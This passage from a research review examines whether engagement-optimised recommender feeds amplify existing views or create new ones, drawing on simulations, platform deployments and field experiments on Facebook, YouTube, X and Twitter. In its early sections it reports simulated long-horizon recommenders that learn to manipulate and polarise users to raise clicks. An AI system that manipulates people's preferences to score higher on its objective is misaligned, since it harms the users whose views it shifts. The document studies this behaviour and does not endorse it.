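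A company's launch tests resemble this outer process. If the company compares versions by watch time over two months, it selects for results over that period, even if every model in the feed predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not study launch tests, and a company compares far fewer versions than their algorithm did. Still, the ranking formula alone may give a misleading idea of the whole objective's time horizon.

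### Long-horizon recommenders in simulation

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a recommender with Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The recommender showed each simulated user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research into polarisation on social media.

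The recommender learned a three-phase strategy. It used about a quarter of the posts to identify a user's political leaning. Next it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on, and then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it could not polarise, mostly got centrist posts.

This is tampering under the definition above, but it is also preference amplification, because every polarised user moved further in a direction they already leaned. The gain was small, since a crude alternative that chose the first ten posts at random and then stuck with the most successful source got a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a largely harmless one was about as good. The result is equally consistent with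 zdgroff's suspicion that manipulation adds little.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which recommenders moved users towards new tastes. (Russell is an author of both this paper and the 2024 one.) The simulation represented each taste as a direction on a circle and started all users near 130°. Users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A long-horizon recommender moved users far from their starting tastes and gathered them in one region. A short-horizon recommender moved them the same way, but less strongly.

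The two simulations suggest that a long horizon doesn't inherently favour either amplifying existing preferences or creating new ones. The result depends on which preferences make users engage most and how much engagement the system loses while shifting users towards them. Amplifying existing preferences probably loses less engagement in many cases, because those users need less of a push.

Carroll and colleagues designed their method so that a platform could check a new recommender before launching it. The platform first trains a model on records of what users saw and chose. The model infers each user's current preferences from her history, then predicts her next choice using an assumed rule that links preferences to choices. The platform then simulates how the same users' preferences would change under the new recommender.

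To judge the result, Carroll and colleagues define two "safe" paths for a user's preferences. On one, her preferences stay as they were, and on the other, they change as they would if she saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for how they would develop without a recommender. (Kalra's experiment in India gave real users something close to this random feed.) They then estimate how much she would have valued the items she chose under the new recommender if her preferences had followed each safe path. If she would have valued them much less, the recommender has changed her preferences a lot.

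The penalised version of the system maximises the sum of three equally weighted terms: engagement under the user's current preferences, and the value of the same items under each of the two safe alternatives. The table gives the average totals per simulated user.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
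| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short horizon, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but the items users chose were worth roughly nothing by their original standards. The penalty raised the sum of the three values from 6.33 to 16.05. It also cut the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the ordinary short-horizon system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few platforms would agree.

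Those figures assume that the method knew exactly how the simulated users' preferences changed. When it had to learn this from past behaviour, the penalty still worked, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised system. But the learned model estimated the unpenalised system's sum at 7.17, more than double its true value. A platform that used the method might therefore correctly identify the worse of two recommenders but underestimate how bad it was. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that real users may behave differently.

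### Whose preferences should count

Both safe paths treat changes that the recommender causes as suspect, but some of these changes are good. If the housing officers really do take bribes and Ruth learns this from her feed, her earlier indifference is a poor standard for judging the change. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should satisfy when preferences change, and find a problem with each.

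| Preferences the system tries to satisfy | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those she has at the end | Gives no weight to what she wanted before |
| Those she has at the start | Can stop her from changing her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | Rules out helping her improve on them |
| Her current ones, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |
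| Her current ones, counting only the next step | Still rewards clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to choose it |
| All the sets she could come to have, acting only if every one favours it or is indifferent | Often allows the system to do nothing at all |

A recommender that maximises total engagement is closest to the first row, because each click reflects the person's tastes at the time and counts in full. This includes the clicks Bob makes after he has become a conspiracy theorist.

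Optimising for the preferences someone starts with doesn't always prevent influence, though it seems safer. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition turns him into a poet and keeps him one, however miserable he is.

They also point out that changing the story can reverse our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. If Bob comes to love opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same scores could describe the influence of a good music teacher. A formula based only on the scores gives the same result in both cases, so someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

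### What platforms have deployed

Russell's argument about systems that maximise click-through depends on how far ahead real systems optimise. A system that optimises only for the next click has no incentive to make users more predictable. Published work from several platforms describes objectives that extend well beyond the next click.

The most direct example is Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, 2023) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to minimise the time between a user's visits. The system had been fully launched for a long time when the paper came out, and Cai reports consistent gains in retention and daily users. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a later trial on Kuaishou's short-video feed, covering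 20% of users, that optimised the long-term relationship between viewers and video creators. Weekly retention rose by 0.021%, which the paper describes as highly significant for a service of that size.

Planning within a single visit has produced larger effects. *RecoMind* (2025) tests a system that plans over a whole session against one that looks one step ahead, on a video platform with 40 million users. The planning system increased the number of videos watched by 8.85% and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%.

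*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, an image-sharing service, with about 12 million users in each group. Ranking that accounted for whether people would return to the images they saved increased clicks on those return visits by 0.95% to 1.42%.

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that Pinterest doesn't simply optimise retention because return visits are sparse, delayed and hard to credit to particular recommendations. They therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts whether people come back. They studied people who had used Pinterest on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and asked what preceded a change to at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% made this change. People who saved images and explored related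 ones in depth were more likely to make it. After adjusting for how much people had seen, they found that those who skimmed many topics were less likely to.

Pinterest now gives an image credit for saves, downloads and screenshots that follow in the same visit, with less credit the later they come. It uses rewards of this kind in its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The rumour about bribery would gain from the same kind of credit, although Pinterest counts actions over a single visit, not over weeks or months. Wang and colleagues also report that longer visits are followed by quicker returns, but they say this evidence is observational, so keen users may both stay longer and return sooner.

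Wang and colleagues looked for a shift from occasional to regular use, which changes what people do and perhaps what they want. A retention objective directly rewards wanting to use the service more, but it rewards a change in someone's politics only if that change brings her back more often. Much of the gain from changing people may therefore come from changing their habits, without the extreme opinions that Russell had in mind.

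These deployments show that the incentive in his argument can exist outside simulations, but not that any platform's system has learned to act on it. Watch time and return visits, like Ruth's clicks, would rise even if a system had only become better at finding what people already liked. A platform could separate the two explanations by running the kind of before-and-after experiment proposed above, giving one group a short-horizon feed and the other a long-horizon feed. It would then need to put both groups on the same feed for a while, as zdgroff suggested for a similar experiment, to see whether the long-horizon group had become easier to predict.

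## Have real feeds strengthened existing views or created new ones?

Social scientists asked this question about newspapers and radio long before ranked feeds existed. For *The People's Choice* (1944), Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed the same voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign. For about half of them, the campaign reinforced a choice they had already made. Fewer than one in ten switched to the other side, which the researchers called conversion. Others began undecided and ended up backing the party that people of their background usually backed, which the researchers called activation. Joseph Klapper reviewed later research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and concluded that mass media mostly reinforce what their audiences already think, partly because people choose what to read and what to remember.

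Klapper made an exception for new issues, where he thought the media were quite good at giving opinions to people who had none to reinforce. So media can often create new preferences even if they rarely change existing ones. A run of posts may not change how Ruth votes, but it may still give her a firm opinion of the council's housing officers. Many experiments on feeds have measured party loyalty, which is where we would expect the least change based on this older research.

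### Meta's experiments during the 2020 election

Researchers from universities and from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran a set of experiments on consenting US users around the 2020 election. Meta could not block the results, but it helped choose the questions. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's outside observer, Michael Wagner, who thought this had reduced the academics' independence but called the studies rigorous.

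In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a randomly chosen subset of more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. On Facebook, the share of posts from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. Users given the chronological feed spent less time on both platforms.

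None of this significantly changed affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Policy disagreement, news knowledge and turnout didn't change significantly either.

This is good evidence against a strong effect that wears off soon after the ranked feed is removed. It is much weaker evidence on whether ranking had already strengthened or created views, because the participants were existing users who had probably seen ranked feeds for years. The chronological feed also changed several things at once, including reducing abuse and increasing misinformation, which might pull attitudes in opposite directions. Iyer reports that participants moved some of their time to TikTok and YouTube, which also rank content, and that they still saw posts from friends who were using ranked feeds.

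An experiment of this kind also can't capture some effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking may change what people post by rewarding some posts more than others. Switching some users to a different feed does not change that incentive for everyone else. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* argues that survey measures of stable attitudes generally don't change in response to short-term product changes.

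A companion experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested reinforcement more directly. It kept the ranked feed but ranked everything from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning lower. The sample had 23,377 users, and the change lasted from late September to late December 2020. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of what treated users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The average treated user saw 92 like-minded posts a day, compared with 143 in the control group.

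People's views didn't soften when that diet shrank, on any of eight measures that included affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They might have softened if the diet had been holding them in place. Nyhan and colleagues rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each measure. A rise of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of the sample to about the 55th. For affective polarisation, the experiment could detect effects as small as 0.019 standard deviations. None of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as people with extreme views or heavy exposure to like-minded sources, was significant after correction for the number of tests.

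The political part of the change was small, though. For the median Facebook user, about 7% of posts were political, and about 55% of those came from like-minded sources. At 267 posts a day, that is roughly ten like-minded political posts, so the experiment may have removed only three or four of them. The other posts it removed were things like holiday photos from friends who vote the same way.

Treated users also reacted at a higher rate to the like-minded posts they still saw. If exposure builds liking, months of lower exposure should have slowed or reversed the growth of their taste for such posts. The higher rate fits better with a stable taste, as does Kalra's finding in India that people shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they saw when they saw fewer of them. But the like-minded posts that still appeared after the demotion presumably had the highest predicted engagement, which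 could have raised the rate even if tastes had weakened a little.

Neither experiment found that feeds strengthened existing preferences or created new ones. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it, and they caution that increasing it might have a larger effect. They call for longer experiments and for experiments on new users, who have no history with the platform. Following new users who start out without a grievance would be especially useful, since the claim that feeds rarely create grievances is mostly about them.

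### YouTube and its extremist channels

Critics worried that YouTube's recommendations were leading ordinary viewers step by step to extremists, which would be creation or conversion on a large scale. In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023), Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues combined a survey of a national US sample with records of what participants watched. Few participants watched extremist channels. Those who did tended to have already shown high levels of racial resentment and hostility towards women, and they often subscribed to the channels or reached them through links on other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels to people who did not subscribe to them.

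These findings make it unlikely that recommendations were a common route to extremism at the time of the study, after YouTube revised its algorithm in 2019. They also fit the idea that resentment comes before viewing. But they don't establish preference amplification, because a link between the two doesn't show whether the videos made the resentment worse. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) adds that recommendations may have first introduced the subscribers to these channels.

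In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the algorithm's contribution from the viewer's. Their bots first watched the videos that a real person had watched. Some then kept copying that person, while others followed the recommendations. On average, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than copying the person did, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When a bot with an extreme history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too.

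On this evidence, viewers' own choices were more partisan than the recommendations, much as in the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. The study found little content amplification, but because bots have no opinions, it doesn't show how the videos affected the opinions of the people who chose them.

Liu and colleagues measured opinions as well as viewing. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. Across three experiments, 7,851 people started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. A "slanted" version of the site mostly suggested videos from the same side as the last one, more heavily than YouTube itself does, while a "balanced" version offered an equal mix of both sides.

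The slant changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but it did not detectably polarise their policy views compared with a week earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few one-sided recommendations radicalise large numbers of people. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. The experiments were also a weak test of whether recommendations create new views, since most Americans presumably have some opinion about guns before they watch a video about them.

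### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Meta experiments removed a feed feature from people who already had it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), the study of X users mentioned earlier, also tested the opposite change.

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed, so Gauthier and colleagues could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active US users through the polling firm YouGov, surveyed them in July, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The second survey was completed by 4,965 people. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so some people in each group had to switch feeds and others did not.

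The table gives the average results at the end, before any statistical adjustment.

| Outcome | Chronological, stayed | Chronological, switched to algorithm | Algorithm, stayed | Algorithm, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans emphasise | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
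| Held anti-Zelensky views | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people to the right on all three political questions, including one on issues such as inflation, immigration and crime and one on Ukraine's president. On an index combining all the questions about policies and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change.

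Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. The estimated change on the same index was 0.02 standard deviations, in the conservative direction if anything. Judging by its reported p-value, the estimate is precise enough to rule out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 standard deviations. The asymmetry therefore isn't just a matter of one of two similar estimates reaching statistical significance and the other missing it.

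The table also shows that people who switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had been using it all along. This would fit with the algorithm having moved its long-term users in the same way earlier, with lasting effect. The similarity could also be a coincidence, because people who choose a chronological feed differ from people who stick with the default.

### How the effect could outlast the algorithm

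Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, and liberal posts about 3%. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organisations were 58% less common. The algorithmic feed also favoured posts that already had many likes, reposts and comments.

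Users then followed some of the accounts they had discovered. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts at the end, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Once somebody follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. After the seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people assigned to switch to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting.

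When a long-term user turns the algorithm off, her feed still includes accounts it led her to follow. If Ruth's ranked feed introduced her to a campaign against the council and she followed it, the campaign's posts will keep arriving in chronological order. This would help explain why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram. It also gives some support to Liu and colleagues' point about YouTube, because a subscription that looks like the viewer's own preference may have started with a recommendation.

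Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which people left Facebook altogether, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed. Leaving reduced political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. In 2020, it reduced reported votes for Trump, but by too little to meet the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. Gauthier and colleagues randomised the feed, not the accounts people followed, so they can't show that the new accounts changed anyone's mind. The share of people who followed any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, which is less than the shifts in opinion of 4.7 to 7.4 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, but much of the effect may have come from what the algorithm showed people during the seven weeks.

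Existing differences between the two groups could also explain the result. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to be white, to have a college degree and to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results. But choosing that feed takes some effort, and people who do so may want more control over what they see and may react differently when they lose it. Data on age and education would not capture this. No participant switched the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment, so the claim that its effects persist rests on comparing two different groups of people.

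### Did X strengthen opinions or create them?

The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. On the Trump investigations, the effect was larger for statements that fewer people agreed with, which Gauthier and colleagues think suggests it was concentrated among loyal Trump supporters. Both patterns suggest that the algorithm strengthened existing views. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, interprets the results similarly in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). She thinks the algorithm influenced specific positions within people's existing political frameworks and did not convert anyone to another party.

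The content of the feeds strengthens this reading. For Democrats, the algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%. For Republicans and Independents, it went from 52.4% to 54.2%. Democrats thus had the larger increase in conservative content and the smaller change in opinion, so the amount of new exposure can't explain the difference by itself. (The algorithm did favour activists from each user's own side, so Republicans may have seen more posts that they found persuasive.)

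The evidence for a party difference is limited. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed, and dividing them by party and then by assigned feed leaves roughly 300 in each group. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. A shift among Democrats would also have been hard to detect on one question, because very few of them considered the Trump investigations unacceptable to begin with.

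Independents, who made up 32% of the sample against 21% for Republicans, also complicate the argument. A loyal Republican becoming angrier about the investigations is fairly clearly amplification, but an Independent coming to dislike Zelensky may not be.

The data can't show whether the feed strengthened existing views or created new ones, because the first survey covered only party and feelings towards each side. Questions on policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine appeared only in the second. Random assignment allows a comparison of group averages at the end, but it doesn't show where any individual started. A participant who ended up hostile to Zelensky may have mildly disliked him, admired him or had no view of him in July. The test proposed earlier needs those missing answers because it compares each person's change with their starting point.

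The pattern across topics seems roughly to fit Klapper's exception for new issues. Opinions changed on the war in Ukraine and the Trump investigations, both fairly recent subjects, but not on party identity, which most people settle much earlier in life. Lazarsfeld's idea of activation may describe the pattern best, since people with a conservative leaning, or no firm leaning, took up conservative positions on the newer subjects. In this report's terms, activation lies between amplification and creation, because the disposition already existed but the opinion may not have.

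The experiment could not have detected effects that take years to develop or effects on new users of X. It probably overstates the effect on occasional users, who see less of the feed. X can also change its algorithm at any time, so the shift might go in a different direction today. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues on Science Media Centre Spain's page that the conservative tilt was a by-product of ranking for engagement, because the most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative. The same kind of ranking might push people to the left on another platform or in another country.

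### Changing the hostility in a feed

Neither the Meta experiments nor Gauthier and colleagues' changed affective polarisation, but experiments that alter the feed's content more directly have. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested whether feeds polarise people by showing them particular kinds of posts, whatever the source. The researchers used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 US users of X during the 2024 election campaign. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people grew less hostile to the other party when they saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and more hostile when they saw more of them. The change was about as large as what normally occurs in the US over three years.

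This is the most direct evidence here that a feed can strengthen an existing resentment. Most people in a US election year already prefer one party and dislike the other at least a little. More exposure to hostile posts increased that dislike and less exposure reduced it, whereas switching X's algorithm on and off did not have opposite effects. But the researchers chose which posts to move, so the experiment shows what a feed could do, not what X's own ranking had done. The treatment lasted only ten days, too short to show whether hostility would keep growing, as in Jiang and colleagues' model, or level off.

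The focus on hostile posts may explain why Nyhan and colleagues found no effect. Their treatment removed a third of like-minded content, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer per day. The result for Facebook's chronological feed is harder to explain this way, since the feed almost halved uncivil content and still left affective polarisation unchanged. However, incivility isn't quite the same as partisan hostility, since a post can swear about football or politely accuse the other party of treason.

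A larger and longer test came out in March 2026, a month after the X study. It is not a replication of that study, because it compares platforms' normal ranking with new alternatives and not with a chronological feed. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave a browser extension to 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. From September 2024 to February 2025, it left the feeds of a control group alone and changed everyone else's according to one of five rules:

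- move posts that show qualities such as curiosity and compassion higher up;
- do the same and also push down insults and outrage;
- replace political posts with ones that defy stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans;
- replace political posts with ones that a language model predicts both sides will value;
- add news from credible outlets across the political spectrum.

On average across the five rules, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties on a 100-point scale narrowed by about 1.5 points, compared with growth of about 0.6 points a year in the US over the past few decades. There was no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence. Individually, the second and fifth rules significantly reduced polarisation.

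The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.027. The "null" results from 2020 and the "significant" ones from 2026 may therefore differ less than the labels suggest. The extension didn't work on phones, so participants still saw the normal feed in the mobile apps. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, partly because people would then have different reasons to post.

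On average, people on the platforms' normal feeds ended up slightly more hostile than people on the alternatives. The normal feeds may have increased hostility, or they may have had no effect while the alternatives reduced it. To tell which, the experiment would have needed a third group with no feed.

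## Does engagement measure what people want, and what changes under another objective?

A feed that makes people more hostile might still be giving them what they want. If Ruth likes reading complaints about her council, it isn't obvious that anyone should design a feed to stop her. Platforms that rank by engagement can argue from revealed preference that someone who scrolls for an hour must have thought the hour worth it.

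Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question whether engagement measures what people want, using the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping that he takes it away, even while she reaches for more. If the bowl had held salad, she would probably have welcomed a refill. The host can't tell from how much she eats whether she wants him to refill the bowl.

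### A user in two minds

Their model gives each user two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead, and wants to see some posts and then do something else. "System 1" reacts only to the post in front of it. If a post appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one, whether or not system 2 has had enough. Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of a post to system 2 while it is still interested;
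- q is the probability, after each post, that system 2 wants another;
- p is the probability that a post hooks system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

Each post also costs the user W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While system 2 is interested, she sees 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps her scrolling for another p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each of them costs her W. This gives

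benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps her from opening the app. The table applies the formulas to invented values, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts seen | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairly moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
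| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.8 | 9/10 | 0 | 0 |

A company that counts posts seen would rate the very moreish feed, from which the user gains nothing, as highly as the one that interests her for longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit. As moreishness rises, engagement climbs until a visit is barely worth making. A small further increase then makes her quit "cold turkey", and the company sees one of its most engaged users suddenly delete her account.

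Moreishness isn't always bad, because a gripping post may also be a better one. Suppose that v in the example rises from 2 towards 3 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user's benefit then increases until p is about 0.55 and then falls, reaching zero at about 0.9, while engagement rises throughout. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit only until that benefit peaks, and session lengths alone don't show where the peak is.

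The platform in this model sells no advertising and aims only to benefit its users. It still makes them worse off because it observes only their behaviour. A charity's browser extension that re-ranked posts by past clicks would have the same problem. Return visits are somewhat better evidence than time spent, since system 2 decides whether to open the app, but they show only that the user expects some benefit, not how much.

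The model assumes that system 2's preferences are the real ones, but someone who says she wants documentaries and watches football may prefer football. It also assumes that tastes are fixed, so in the model a moreish feed could waste Ruth's evening but could not change her opinion of the council.

### What Twitter's ranking promoted

Smitha Milli and colleagues checked whether behaviour and considered preference diverge by asking people about the posts they see, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users of Twitter. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and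 said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards a political out-group, by 0.24. Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological list, and 46% expressed out-group hostility, compared with 38%.

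Overall, users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline. The ranking therefore seems to have increased use of the service while showing people political tweets they would rather not have seen. On other subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets.

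Participants also felt worse about their political out-group after reading the algorithm's tweets. These reactions to single tweets don't show a lasting change in attitude, and Milli and colleagues point to the Facebook and Instagram experiment with chronological feeds, which found no such change. The sample in Milli and colleagues' study was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The algorithm had also helped users find accounts to follow, so the chronological list reflects its influence as well as their own choices.

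Tweets from the user's out-group made up 16% of political tweets in the algorithm's ranked list and 11% in the chronological one, so the algorithm did not isolate users from the other side. The in-group share hardly differed between the two lists.

### Replies to posts people dislike

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason for the gap. In autumn 2024, the researchers surveyed 715 US users of X about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts these people followed, and measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

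The researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking of those values in the posts. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For posts from followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. For the values that the algorithm amplified, it was −0.15, so posts that conflicted with a user's values were somewhat more likely to appear in their feed. The table breaks the results down by party.

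| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Only 6.8% of the recorded reactions were replies, but X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. With that weighting, replies would make up about two thirds of the total if every other reaction counted as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this produces a loop, particularly for Democrats, in which a user argues with a post that offends her, the system predicts more replies to similar posts, and it shows her more of them.

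The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies, and they say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, so the misalignment is well supported only for Democrats.

Apart from any effect of arguments, the feed may have looked misaligned because the algorithm demoted posts expressing care for others and promoted posts expressing tradition, conformity to rules and societal security. Most people rank caring near the top when researchers ask about their values, so a feed that demotes it would look misaligned with almost anyone's.

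Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, supported the reply-based explanation after the study came out. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in feeds. He said X had recently multiplied that predictor's weight by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is a former executive's claim about his own product. If it is right, X greatly reduced provocation while still optimising for engagement, by giving predicted replies more weight on friends' posts.

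### Facebook's points for comments and angry faces

Facebook had tried to favour friends much earlier, with worse results. In January 2018, it announced that its news feed would promote "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations between friends and family, over passively consumed videos and articles. Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on the site.

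Facebook put this goal into practice by scoring posts on the interactions they received. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, citing leaked internal documents, that a like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. Ten substantial comments could count as much as 300 likes, whether they were friendly or hostile.

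Facebook's researchers warned internally that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Experiments on individual users' feeds cannot capture this kind of change in what publishers and parties post.

The Washington Post, using documents from the same leak, reported in 2021 that Facebook had given the angry-face emoji five times the weight of a like from 2017. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which attracted angry faces were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, abuse or low-quality news. Facebook had begun to lower the weight in 2018 and cut it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on the site did not fall.

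Those results come from leaked summaries of internal work and concern what people saw, not what they came to believe. They still suggest that the extra weight on anger gained Facebook little or nothing by its own measure.

### Ranking by what users say they want

Reweighting still bases the ranking on behaviour. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on approval. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, −1 if she did not and 0 if she was indifferent, then chose the ten highest-scoring tweets from the roughly 20 in her two lists, breaking ties at random.

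This feed contained less anger, less partisanship and less out-group hostility than Twitter's ranking. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell because the feed showed fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as under Twitter's ranking. Users' feelings about the two sides after reading the tweets did not differ significantly between the two rankings.

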